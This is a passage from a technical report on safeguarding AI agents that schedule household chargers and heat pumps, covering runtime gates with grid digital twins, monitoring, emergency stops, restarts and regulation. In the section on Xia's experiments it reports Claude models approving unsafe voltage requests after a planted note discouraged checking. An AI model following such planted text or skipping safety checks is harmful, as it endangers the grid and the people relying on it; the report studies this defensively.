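Some of the most valuable services a fleet can provide to the grid require a fast response. One British reserve service requires full delivery within 30 seconds. If a load controller had sold 100 megawatts of that service and its devices applied a ten-minute random delay, only about 5 megawatts would respond in time. A power budget that refills at 5 megawatts a minute would also make the response too slow. Without an exception, these safeguards would keep household devices out of fast reserve, and the grid operator would have to buy it elsewhere.

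An exception to these limits is easier to keep narrow if the agent can't trigger it. For services that respond to grid frequency, each device can measure the frequency itself and act when it crosses an agreed level. The agent may choose which batteries take part a day in advance, but it can't declare an emergency. The devices should respond gradually or at slightly different levels, so that they don't all switch at once and repeat the problem Germany had at 50.2 hertz.

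Some services instead need a message from the grid operator, which should carry the operator's digital signature, an amount and an end time. Software outside the agent checks these against the contract before it lifts any limit.

The exception should also cover only as much power as the company has sold, and only in the direction that helps. If the example fleet has sold 50 megawatts of reserve for when frequency is low, a named group of devices may discharge or cut consumption, up to a total of 50 megawatts. Those devices still may not increase consumption quickly, and the rest of the fleet stays under the ordinary budget. When the service ends, each device returns to normal after a random delay of up to ten minutes, so the 50 megawatts of load return at about 5 megawatts a minute.

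Each exception adds to the worst case. With a maximum budget of 20 megawatts and an exception for 50, a fault that affected both could change the load by 70 megawatts at once. The company should compare that total with what the grid can absorb. If it sells another 100 megawatts of reserve next year, the total rises to 170 megawatts with the same budget.

Safety cut-outs need an exception as well. A charger that overheats must stop immediately, and the draft UK regulations require appliances to override any signal that would put people or property at risk. Such faults normally affect a few devices at a time.

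An emergency button for stopping a misbehaving agent should first block new commands and leave the devices as they are, because switching them all off would itself cause a large and sudden drop in demand. Staff can then cancel the agent's schedules and return the fleet to its normal plan within the same power budget that limits the agent.

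## Checking a command against the state of the grid before it runs

A runtime gate is software outside the agent that approves or rejects each command before it reaches a device. The gate can predict what a command would do by using a network twin, a computer model of the grid in its current state. It can then reject a command that would overload the transformer on a particular street, even if the command is within the agent's power budget, which limits only how many megawatts the agent can move.

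A load controller usually has no detailed model of the local network, so the twin will often belong to the network operator. The load controller can send its commands to the operator for checking, or work within limits the operator calculated in advance.

### From a proposed command to a decision

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes one of the simplest designs. The agent must propose a typed command by choosing an action from a short list and filling in the required values. The prototype offers four actions: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one point, or do nothing. A version for a car-charging fleet might accept "start 15 chargers on this street at 7 kilowatts". The gate rejects commands with missing values, unknown devices or numbers outside the allowed range. This catches malformed commands, but a well-formed command can still overload a line.

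The gate then copies the grid's current state into the twin, applies the command there, calculates the new power flows and checks them against fixed limits. In Rafy's prototype, the network must stay in one piece, every line and generator must stay within its rating, and the total load disconnected must stay within a set limit, with a separate limit for critical customers. If the result passes every test, the gate releases the command. If it fails any, the gate sends nothing to the devices, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

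Suppose the transformer on the street with 40 chargers from the first section can carry 250 kilowatts, and the houses are drawing 120. Starting 15 chargers adds 105 kilowatts, so the twin predicts a total of 225 and the gate releases the command. Starting 20 would bring the total to 260, so the gate would reject that command.

Engineers already work in a similar way. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) points out that they check voltages, line flows and input assumptions before acting on a computer study, no matter who or what produced it.

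### The release rule and its assumptions

The rule has two conditions, and the gate releases a command only if both are true:

release = (the command is well formed) and (the predicted state is within every limit)

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside the limits, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Every command to a device goes through the gate.
- Devices carry out only the commands that the gate has released.
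- The twin exactly predicts every quantity that the limits cover.

The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the result. The first two concern access control and are hard to satisfy for household devices, because the owner's app and the vendor cloud can both bypass a load controller's gate. The third is never exactly true. The guarantee also covers only the limits written into the gate, so a gate with no voltage limit will release a command that pushes the voltage too high.

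### TwinGridShield with accurate and inaccurate models

Rafy tested the gate on a standard 14-node model of a transmission grid, with 500 trials under normal conditions and 500 under a simulated attack. A random generator, not a language model, proposed the commands. Rafy set it to propose an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack, and it did so in 421 of the 500 trials. Because Rafy chose this rate for the experiment, it does not measure how often attackers succeed against real agents.

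Checking only each command's format let all 421 unsafe commands through. A filter that searched the agent's input for suspicious wording let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none of the 421 through and didn't block any safe commands.

This result is weaker than it sounds because Rafy used the same grid model to label commands as unsafe and to run the gate, so the gate's decisions were bound to match the labels if the software worked. Rafy acknowledges this and considers the real test to be a second experiment, in which the gate kept its original model but the simulated grid differed from it.

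| Difference between model and grid | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Load readings wrong by up to 20% | 5.63% |
| True line ratings 5% below the model's | 10.24% |
| True line ratings 10% below the model's | 16.85% |
| True line ratings 20% below the model's | 30.09% |

Errors in the load readings did less harm than errors in the ratings, because some load readings were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the rating errors all made the lines look stronger than they were. On the example street, if the transformer can actually carry only 200 kilowatts, the 15 chargers the gate had just approved would overload it.

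The 5% row is the most worrying for a practical design, because a rating can easily be off by that much on a hot day or after years of wear. In this test, an error of that size let one unsafe command in ten through. The percentages depend on the random source, which picked its unsafe commands from the most severe ones available, and on line ratings that Rafy invented to make the limits matter. Real commands that only slightly exceed a limit might get through more often.

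### When the gate reads the same false data as the agent

A gate adds little protection if its data and the agent's data are wrong in the same way, because a command that wrongly looks safe in the agent's data will also look safe in the gate's. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated local network with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations.

Each request was for the network operator to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the local voltage. A request was unsafe if granting it would push the voltage anywhere more than 5% above its nominal level. Xia deliberately placed all 1,654 requests close to this limit.

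The conventional gate used a digital twin of the network and the usual statistical tests for bad readings. With unaltered data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When an attacker falsified the data from the solar installations, it approved 95% of unsafe requests.

Xia's alternative also reads the electricity meters of four customers near the installations, over a channel the attacker doesn't control. It adds the predicted rise in voltage to each measured voltage and compares the sum with the limit. If the request passes, the gate applies part of the change and checks that the voltage responds as the twin predicted before it allows the rest. Under the same attack, this gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests but rejected 22% of safe ones. Attacks adapted to this gate raised its failure rate to 87%. After Xia corrected the weakness they exposed, adapted attacks raised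 it to 20%.

The 22% rejection rate for safe requests overstates how often they would be rejected in normal operation, because all of them lay within 1% of the voltage limit. The meter check alone rejected 56% of the safe requests closest to the limit but only 1% of those furthest from it. An operator could reserve the extra check for requests close to the limit. It would still be too slow for the fastest grid services, since a meter can take minutes to respond.

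Widening the conventional gate's safety margin, a simpler remedy, worked badly. With an extra 0.5% margin below the limit, the gate still approved 71% of unsafe requests under attack and rejected about half of the safe ones. With a 1% margin, it approved 22% of unsafe requests and rejected every safe one.

Ordinary mistakes in the records can also cause a gate to approve unsafe requests. Most houses connect to one of three phases, which are separate live wires in the same cable, and network companies often have the wrong one on file. When a solar installation was on a different phase from the one in the records, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the meter-based gate approved 12%. The extra meters helped less here because the operator locates them using the same faulty records. A company that buys a second source of data should therefore check what the two sources share,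 including the database that links each meter to a wire.

### Claude models with a voluntary and a required check

Xia also had language models decide on the requests. In November 2026, three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) worked through 1,500 simulated episodes with tools to estimate the network's state, predict a request's effect and read customers' meters. At first, no gate checked their decisions.

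The agents did better than Xia had expected. They read the meters in at least 89% of episodes without being told to, detected that the readings differed from the falsified estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request. None of the 174 unsafe requests in the false-data cases led to a voltage violation, whereas a simple program that relied on the estimate would have carried out all of them.

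But nothing required the agents to check. When Xia planted a note that discouraged checking, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them at the point where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. These numbers are small, but the note was only one sentence in a data field.

Written instructions may not be a reliable fix. When the prompt described the checking procedure, no model fully approved an unsafe request in the false-data cases, even with the planted note. But in the cases with wrong phase records, violations fell from four to one for Haiku and rose from one to four for Sonnet, out of 23 unsafe requests each. Neither change is statistically significant. When Xia applied the meter-based gate outside the agents, to their decisions, the gate prevented seven violations across the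 three models and caused none.

Because the agents were cautious, they also allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra export requested in safe cases with honest data. The gate allowed 96% in those cases when the simple program made the proposals.

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version, they could choose whether to use it. In the other, the grid carried out a command only if the gate had approved that exact command.

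| Model | Episodes using the optional tool | Violations, tool optional | Violations, tool mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |

Making the tool mandatory did not reduce violations, and the small increases could easily be due to chance. In all but one case, the gate had approved the command that caused the violation, mostly because the phase records were wrong. In the remaining case, the gate's own trial step pushed the voltage 0.01% over the limit. Once an agent nearly always uses a checker, the checker's errors determine how many violations remain.

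The check should be mandatory. A program that never used the tool caused 72 violations when the tool was optional. It caused none when the tool was mandatory, but it also got nothing done because the grid refused all its commands. The requirement reduced the safe export that Haiku allowed by five percentage points and that Sonnet allowed by two, though neither drop was statistically significant. A reduction that small is worth accepting because an update, a planted note or a different model could cause an agent to stop using the tool voluntarily.

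### Who should make the safety decision

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most direct official advice on this question. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

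The guidance is voluntary and written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so it doesn't bind a household that lets an assistant run its heat pump. It uses "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people or property, which is narrower than keeping the grid in balance, but its advice suits both purposes. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, checking the AI's output against other sensors, and keeping a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

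TwinGridShield follows this advice fairly well, because its language model can only propose commands, and fixed calculations decide whether they are safe. Using a second language model to approve the first one's commands fits the advice badly, and there is now some evidence on how well such approval works.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared five ways of handling an agent's commands on a simulated chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios. The commands either ran unchecked or were first checked by a second call to the same language model, a simulation of the next 30 minutes, a set of written rules, or the rules and a simulation together. Without any agent, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

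| Model | No check | Second model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding at new alarms | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The figures are numbers of shutdowns, so lower is better. None of the checks was best in every row. The second model increased shutdowns in two of the five rows and reduced them in only one, a poor result given the extra time and money it takes. The rules helped the weakest model most, perhaps because filling in the required form made it more likely to produce a usable command.

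Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two shutdowns may be chance. All four models they tested are small. Their simulation was an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. They also paused the plant's clock while the agent and the checks ran. When GPT-5 nano responded to new alarms, a decision checked by simulation took about two minutes on average. That delay is often acceptable for a cooling system but too long for a grid that has just lost a power station.

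In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and the agent without a simulation lowered the drum's target liquid level, which drained it faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if nobody had intervened. The agent with the simulation chose different settings and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

A person can also make the final decision. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a language model that helps operators study a model of the Greek transmission grid. Ordinary software around the language model restricts it to listed tools and a limited number of steps, and requires an operator's approval for any action with outside effects. The software also inserts every number the operator sees directly from the calculation that produced it.

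These rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models, including runs with hostile input. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the same model carried out the action without approval in all 45 runs that should have required it. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request.

That is good evidence that software can make an agent wait for approval, but it doesn't show that the approval is useful, because a program played the operator and approved the proposals automatically. In 11 of the 310 runs in the main series of tests, the language model chose the wrong data source, date, hour or number of records, so its answers gave genuine figures for a different question. The layer shows the source and time beside each figure, so an attentive operator could notice the mistake, but the researchers have not tested whether operators do and leave that to a later study.

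### After a rejection

After a check blocks a command, the agent still has to find a safe one. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, found that checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but that the agents often failed to find a permitted alternative before they ran out of turns. In a charging fleet, that failure could leave thousands of cars with empty batteries in the morning. A rejection is more useful if it states the limit and the excess, such as "10 kilowatts over the transformer's rating", so that the agent can start 18 chargers instead of 20.

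In four of the chemical plant scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single actions they evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. In such cases, an agent should hand over to a person quickly instead of using up its remaining attempts.

The release rule can also block helpful commands when the grid is already outside its limits. Suppose the transformer rated at 250 kilowatts is carrying 280, and the agent proposes pausing two chargers. The load would fall to 266 kilowatts, which is still too high, so a gate that accepts only fully safe results would reject the command and leave the load at 280.

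In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on a small simulated grid that needed several steps to recover. The strict rule blocked recovery in all 21 attempts. A graded rule, which released a command if it caused no new overload and made no existing one noticeably worse, allowed recovery in all 21. A simpler rule, which only required that the total of all overloads not rise by more than a small amount, allowed recovery in at most 9. On the full set of scenarios, the simpler rule allowed recovery in 96 of 120 attempts and the graded rule in all 120.

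A graded rule suits a gate whose fleet may have to help in an emergency. But the rule needs a clear condition for when it applies, or an agent could use it to keep a line slightly overloaded all day. One such condition is a time limit, after which the gate passes the problem to an operator.

### Sequences, fast changes and real fleets

TwinGridShield checks one command against one snapshot of the grid. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves a large gap, because a series of individually permitted actions can together break a limit, even without an attacker. It is a position paper that draws its examples from telecommunications and medicine and reports no experiment, but the same problem can easily occur on the example street. Suppose the twin updates its readings every five minutes, and two agents each ask to start 15 chargers within the same minute.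 The gate predicts a load of 225 kilowatts for each request and releases both, and the transformer then carries 330 kilowatts.

The gate can avoid this error by handling requests one at a time, as the shared budget's ledger does, and adding each released command to the twin immediately, without waiting for new readings. Like the power budget, it also has to count scheduled commands and restarts after a pause. Slower sequences are harder to handle, such as a hundred small changes over a day that each leave the grid a little less able to withstand a failure. Zhou and colleagues tested sequences of up to eight steps, but these were for recovering from an overload, not ones that gradually cause it. None of these studies tested a gate against a long series of small commands from a fleet.

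The digital twins in all four grid studies also leave out fast changes. They calculate the state in which the network would settle after a command, but not how it gets there, so they would miss a sudden fall in frequency. A command to start 500 megawatts of chargers across a country might pass every line and voltage check and still use up much of the grid's fast reserve. Until gates simulate these fast changes, limits on megawatts per minute have to cover the risk, and gates should be used alongside them.

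None of these studies controlled a real fleet. Rafy's gate took less than a millisecond on 14 nodes, which gives little idea of how long a check would take on a national network with millions of devices. In a real fleet, some chargers would also be offline or respond late, and owners would override others. CISA advises testing on separate infrastructure first, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, and finally in production. A load controller could add a stage in which the gate records its decisions for several months without enforcing them. Comparing the twin's predictions with later meter readings would show the model's typical error, which the company could use to set its safety margins.

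## Monitoring, grid-side protection and recovery

Every limit on an agent can fail. A gate may rely on a wrong line rating, or a software update may remove the random delay from every charger of one brand. The company that runs the fleet then has to notice the problem and stop the agent without causing a second disturbance. Meanwhile, the grid operator, who may not know that an agent is involved, has to keep the grid stable.

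### What the fleet operator should record

For each command, the company should record the request or approved plan behind it, the readings the agent relied on and their age, the versions of the model and its instructions, the gate's decision, and what the device then did. Staff can then tell whether a harmful command came from a bad request, an old reading or a change made after the command left the agent. The version of the instructions is easy to forget, but small changes to it can matter a lot. In El Makroum and colleagues' tests, a few lines of instructions turned answers that were always wrong into answers that were always right.

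The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete these records. The devices or the vendor cloud should keep separate records, because a compromised platform can alter a command after the agent has logged it. The clocks need to agree to within about a second. Otherwise, 10,000 heaters that switched on together may appear in the log to have switched on over several minutes.

Detailed records reveal when people are at home. A company can delete the household records after a few weeks, unless investigators need them, and keep the totals in megawatts for longer.

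### Signs of unusual coordination

The clearest warning sign is many devices changing at once. If all 40,000 chargers in the example fleet receive a start command and each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 67 should start each second. Several hundred starts in one second would mean the delay has failed in part of the fleet. On most evenings the company can't calculate an exact expected rate, so it has to compare each minute with the same hour on similar days.

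Commands that nobody requested are another warning sign. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest comparing the grid operator's requests with the commands that load controllers then send to devices, and blocking commands that don't match. For example, commands that add up to a 180-megawatt reduction don't match a request for 50 megawatts. The same comparison works for customers' requests, provided the record of each request comes from the customer's app rather than from the agent, because an agent misled by planted text could report that text as a request.

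This comparison can't detect legitimate requests that do harm in combination, such as 50,000 cars that all charge at 2 am. To detect those, the company needs to compare the fleet's total consumption with a forecast. A gap of 45 megawatts may be alarming at an hour when the forecast is usually right to within 10, and ordinary at an hour when it is often wrong by 40. The forecast should come from software separate from the agent, because if the agent both forecasts and schedules, a misread price distorts the forecast and the schedule alike, and the gap may look small.

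It is also hard to tell whether a single device has been attacked, because customers change their minds. *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates* (Chen, Jacob and Zhang, 2026) examines 1,213 real charging sessions at the California Institute of Technology. In 45 of them, drivers changed the energy they wanted or their departure time after charging had begun, so a detector that treated every change as suspicious would have flagged all 45. One driver cut a request from 68 kilowatt-hours to 34, and another raised one by half.

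Their own detector scores the current request and, if the driver has changed it, how closely the change resembles those real drivers make. It performed best in validation among the 22 families of models they compared. But its model of normal changes is based on at most 51 examples from one site, and the attacks in the benchmark were simulated. Another fleet operator would need to retrain it on data from its own customers.

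Even a good detector produces too many alarms for staff to investigate one by one. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions, 40,000 chargers will produce about 400 false alarms a night. The nightly count is more useful than the individual alarms. If the errors are independent, the count should vary by only about 20, so a night with 800 deserves attention even though nobody can say which alarms are real.

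Large changes in demand are easier to detect. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) simulated simultaneous drops in two households' demand, either by half or to zero, and a model trained on normal consumption detected both cases well. An agent that lowered the temperature by half a degree in 60,000 homes would change each home's demand much less, so such an error is more likely to show up in the fleet's total.

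### Who may stop the agent

Anyone on shift should be able to block the agent's new commands without needing approval. Blocking them on a false alarm does little harm because the devices carry on as they are. Software can also block commands automatically, for instance when they exceed the power budget. The grid operator needs a telephone number that someone answers at any hour, and the company should agree in advance to block the agent's new commands if the operator asks.

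Sending the whole fleet back to local settings has larger effects, so that step can reasonably require two people and a call to the grid operator. Restoring the agent's authority should be harder still, and should wait until someone has found the cause.

The stop can't depend on the agent's cooperation or on the platform that may be at fault. Lakshminarayana and colleagues raise the possibility of a secure backup channel through which people could override household devices when an outage is imminent. They warn that the channel would itself be a risk, since it would reach every device. One way to reduce that risk is to limit the channel to a single message, "return to local settings after a random delay". Someone who misused it could then inconvenience customers but couldn't choose what the devices do or make them all act in the same second.

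### A safe stop

Suppose that early one evening the example fleet has 10,000 chargers and 30,000 heat pumps running, while another 15,000 cars are plugged in and waiting for cheap power. The fleet is drawing 130 megawatts. Switching everything off would remove all 130 megawatts of demand at once. Resetting every charger to a factory setting of "charge when connected" would add 105 megawatts.

A safer stop happens in stages. Staff first block new commands from the agent, revoke its key, and cancel any stored schedules that would do harm in the next hour. They also tell the grid operator which services the fleet can no longer provide, since the operator may be relying on the fleet's batteries.

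Each device then waits a random time of up to 30 minutes and switches to the local settings that its permission scope specifies, such as the household's own charging timer. Even if all the waiting cars then started to charge, the increase would average 3.5 megawatts a minute, within the 5-megawatt refill rate of the earlier power budget. The device has to choose the delay itself so that the delay still works if the connection fails partway through the stop.

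Half an hour is too long to let a local overload continue. If the agent has overloaded a street's transformer, staff should pause that street's chargers first. Pausing one street's chargers quickly does not harm the national grid.

Household timers can be set for the same time, so the fleet may start together some hours after a stop that seemed to go well. The company should calculate in advance how much power its fleet would draw under local settings over the day after a stop.

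### Staggered restart

A long stop leaves houses cold and cars half-charged, so the fleet will need more power afterwards than it did before. Normally, half of the 60,000 heat pumps might be running, drawing 60 megawatts in total. After several hours off, nearly all of them may need to run, drawing about 120 megawatts.

The company could restart them in 12 groups of 5,000, five minutes apart, with random delays inside each group. Each group adds at most 10 megawatts, and the restart takes about an hour. Homes with vulnerable residents go first. Before starting each new group, staff check that the grid operator agrees and that the previous group drew roughly as much power as they expected. If it drew much more, they wait.

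The grid may still be weak at this point. *Data Center-Aware Load Pickup in Power System Restoration* (2026) deals with data centres that return to a partly restored grid while other customers are reconnecting. The data centres' demand can rise or fall without warning, so their on-site batteries have to be ready to supply or absorb power. Home batteries can do the same during a fleet's restart if the company keeps them partly charged.

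All of this can run on an ordinary schedule while the agent is still blocked. Once the load is steady, the company can give the agent back control of the devices, one group at a time.

### Generator settings that leave room for a sudden change

The grid operator can prepare for a sudden change in demand without knowing which fleet might cause it. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2019), in *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks*, proposed two algorithms, SAFE and IMMUNE, that protect power lines in this way. (MAD stands for manipulation of demand, their term for load-altering attacks.)

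When demand jumps, each generator automatically supplies a fixed share of the increase. If one reaches its maximum, the others supply more. The operator doesn't control which lines carry the extra power in those first moments, and some may overload. Operators normally choose the cheapest generator settings that keep every line within its capacity. The SAFE and IMMUNE algorithms look for settings that would also keep every line within capacity after demand at each place rises or falls by up to a chosen percentage, in any combination.

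SAFE makes every generator keep enough room to provide its full share in either direction. Changes in line flow are then proportional to changes in demand, so the algorithm can calculate the worst change for each line in advance and set that much capacity aside:

usable capacity = line's capacity − largest possible change in its flow

It then finds, in a single calculation, the cheapest settings within the usable capacities. IMMUNE lets some generators run closer to their limits. It starts from the ordinary cheapest settings, works out the worst change for each line, reduces the usable capacity of any line that could overload, and repeats these steps until no line could overload.

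On the 39-node New England model, ordinary operation costs $41,264 an hour. The table shows how much each algorithm adds.

| Change in demand covered | SAFE | IMMUNE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 7% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 8% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 9% | No solution | 5.3% |

The paper's introduction puts IMMUNE's added cost at 2% for an 8% change, but its detailed costs work out at 2.7%. Results depend heavily on the network. A 30-node model could cover a 22% change at no extra cost. At 30%, SAFE added 8.8% to the cost and IMMUNE found no solution, and at 31% both failed.

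Lines can often carry an overload for a short time, so Soltan and colleagues also developed a way to check in advance whether the operator could clear any overload by changing the generators' output. By that standard, the New England model can handle demand changes of up to 9.6% and the 30-node model up to 37%. This check adds no cost in normal operation, but the lines have to withstand the overload until the operator acts.

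The algorithms protect only lines. They assume the grid already has enough inertia and reserve to hold its frequency, treat the set of running power stations as fixed, and use simplified equations that leave out voltage. The tests assume controllable devices are spread in proportion to demand, so a fleet that is small nationally could still change demand by more than 8% in places where its customers are clustered.

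Customers would pay the extra cost every hour, whether or not anything went wrong. Covering 5% with IMMUNE is cheap enough to consider doing routinely. Higher levels of coverage make more sense for certain hours, such as a night when very large fleets plan to charge or a period when a load controller has reported a fault.

### Extra reserve and where to put it

Reserve protects the frequency, which SAFE and IMMUNE assume is stable. The British simulations by Maksud and Lakshminarayana show that the batteries' settings matter as well as their size. Without the added batteries, a sudden load increase of 660 megawatts was enough to push frequency below its normal range. Adding 500 megawatts of batteries that reach full power when frequency is off by 0.5 hertz raised that threshold to only 679 megawatts. Setting the same batteries to reach full power at 0.2 hertz raised it to 1,027 megawatts.

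Both settings gave the same threshold for load shedding, 1,541 megawatts, so an operator worried only about disconnecting customers needs more megawatts rather than a more sensitive setting. An operator worried about frequent small disturbances has reason to prefer the more sensitive setting.

The batteries' location made a smaller difference. Frequency took about 40 seconds to fall to the load-shedding level when the batteries were in the same zone as the 1,541-megawatt rise, and 28 seconds when they were spread over several zones. This is a weak argument for concentrating batteries in one place, because nobody knows in advance where an agent will go wrong.

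Fast reserve gives slower controls time to restore the grid's frequency. In a simulation by Forystek and colleagues, the generators' own controllers kept the grid stable after a rise in load but left its frequency off target. Correcting this requires load frequency control, which in their model, like load shedding, receives measurements over a communication network. A network failure could therefore weaken the grid's protection at the same time as it cuts a company off from its fleet. The grid operator and the company should use different telecommunications providers where possible.

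### Why detection is hard from both sides

A grid operator can see total demand, and sometimes the demand at a substation, but not the individual devices behind it. Each load controller monitors only its own devices and has no information about the state of the grid or other companies' commands. If several controllers add load in the same minute, each controller's data may show its plan working as intended while the operator sees a rise in demand it can't explain.

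Grid operators can handle large changes in demand much more easily when they have notice. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note that British demand jumped by about 1.6 gigawatts after England beat Germany at football in the 2020 European Championship. In April 2020, Indian demand fell by 31 gigawatts when the government asked people to turn off their lights. Operators had expected both events and had power stations ready. A much smaller change could cause more trouble if operators did not expect it.

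Software can quickly recognise a load-altering attack from changes in voltage and frequency. In one simulation that Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe, a trained neural network produced a result within 89 milliseconds on a 57-node grid. But this method needs sensors that report several times a second, and real grids have few of them. Even with those sensors, the operator learns only roughly where the change began, perhaps which substation, and not which devices or company caused it.

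Fast diagnosis may matter less than it seems, because automatic reserve responds to frequency whatever the cause. The cause becomes important over the following minutes. If a power station has failed, the operator can replace its output, but if an agent is repeating a bad command every quarter of an hour, somebody has to telephone the load controller.

A wrong diagnosis can also do damage. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the engineering association IEEE, points out that sudden swings in the power demand of large data centres can look like load-altering attacks. An operator who disconnected a district because of a false alarm would cause the kind of disturbance the alarm is meant to prevent.

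The report also warns that detectors tested only in idealised models often fail when they meet real protection equipment, noisy measurements and delays. Detectors that learn from data are fragile when conditions change, and the rapid growth of chargers and heat pumps changes conditions every year. High scores in simulation therefore justify trying a detector alongside existing methods, but not letting it disconnect customers by itself.

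Grid operators and load controllers would both see more if they shared totals. Each load controller could tell the operator how many megawatts it plans to use in each area for every quarter-hour, then report what its fleet actually used. The operator could warn load controllers when reserve is low. None of these messages has to identify a household. Investigators would also need device logs to find the individual devices, and Lakshminarayana and colleagues expect that customers would have to consent to sharing them. They also suggest federated learning, in which devices help train a shared detector without sharing their raw data, though small household devices may lack the memory and computing power.

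Recovery also needs more study. Lakshminarayana and colleagues say that researchers have paid too little attention to isolating an attack over the longer term. Anyone planning how to stop and restart a fleet therefore has to rely mostly on their own rehearsals.

### Testing before the agent controls the whole fleet

If a company increases an agent's authority in stages, it can find many faults before they matter. The illustrative values below are for an agent that will eventually schedule 40,000 chargers.

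| Stage | Scale | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whole fleet, 3,000 varied nights | No night exceeds the power budget or overloads a modelled transformer |
| Laboratory | Real chargers connected to a simulated grid | Chargers apply the random delay and return to local settings when the connection fails |
| Small group | 100 chargers (0.7 MW), 30 nights | Staff can trace every command to a request, and every charger obeys a rehearsed stop |
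| First enlargement | 1,000 chargers (7 MW), 30 nights | Consumption stays within the forecast's usual error |
| Second enlargement | 10,000 chargers (70 MW), 30 nights | A full stop and restart stay within the power budget |
| Whole fleet | 40,000 chargers (280 MW) | Staff repeat the stop every six months |

The laboratory stage is worth including because Zografopoulos and colleagues find that methods tested with real equipment in the loop work far more reliably in practice than those tested only in idealised models. The small group should first be spread across many streets, so that a mistake can't overload one transformer. A later group should have many chargers on a few streets, since the scattered group can't reveal local overloads.

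Thirty nights without a fault prove less than they seem to. An agent that makes a serious scheduling error one night in a hundred has a 74% chance of getting through them cleanly. As a rule of thumb, if no fault appears in a number of independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below:

highest plausible fault rate = 3 ÷ number of trials

Thirty nights without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 10% of nights. Adding chargers doesn't lower that limit if one agent schedules them all, because they share its mistakes. The remaining evidence has to come from simulation. Three thousand simulated nights without a failure would put the rate below 0.1%, as long as they include late data, odd prices and planted text as well as ordinary evenings.

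Each rehearsal needs its own pass mark. A company might require that the agent's commands stop within a minute, that 99% of chargers reach local settings within 35 minutes, and that total load never changes faster than the power budget allows. In the full fleet, the remaining 1% would be 400 chargers, or 2.8 megawatts, and staff should find out why they didn't respond. The company should warn the grid operator before each large rehearsal and choose a time when the grid has plenty of reserve. At least one rehearsal should be at night, when the chargers run, with only the usual staff on duty.

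If a stage fails, the agent goes back to the previous one after the repair. It should go back to simulation whenever it gets a new model, changed instructions or a new kind of device, even if the change is only a few lines of text.

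## Legal duties of those who control load

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. The UK government acknowledges that Britain does not yet have cyber security legislation for load controllers. A company there can put an AI agent in charge of hundreds of megawatts without a licence, but that is due to change in March 2028. The European Union and the United States regulate parts of load control, but neither has an equivalent licence.

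### Who answers for an agent's command

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the duties fall on the companies and people around it.

| Party | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Product security rules, with new appliance regulations planned | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Load controller | Licence from March 2028, further security duties from 300 MW | NIS2 Directive, and the electricity cybersecurity code if an authority selects the company |
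| AI provider | No load control duties unless it creates or changes control signals | AI Act, with the strictest duties if the system is a safety component |
| Customer | Probably none for their own devices | None for personal use |

In Britain, the main question is who creates the control signal. If a load controller buys access to an AI model and uses its own software to turn the model's output into commands, the load controller most plausibly creates the signal. An AI company that runs the whole agent and holds the credentials looks like a load controller itself. The UK government wants to license whoever makes the decisions that determine how an appliance responds, and that could be either company. None of the worked examples it published in August 2026 involves an AI agent.

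The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could also apply to some AI companies as managed service providers, which run IT systems for other organisations. *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes new duties for these providers. A company that operates an agent for a load controller might count as one, but a company that only sells access to a model probably wouldn't.

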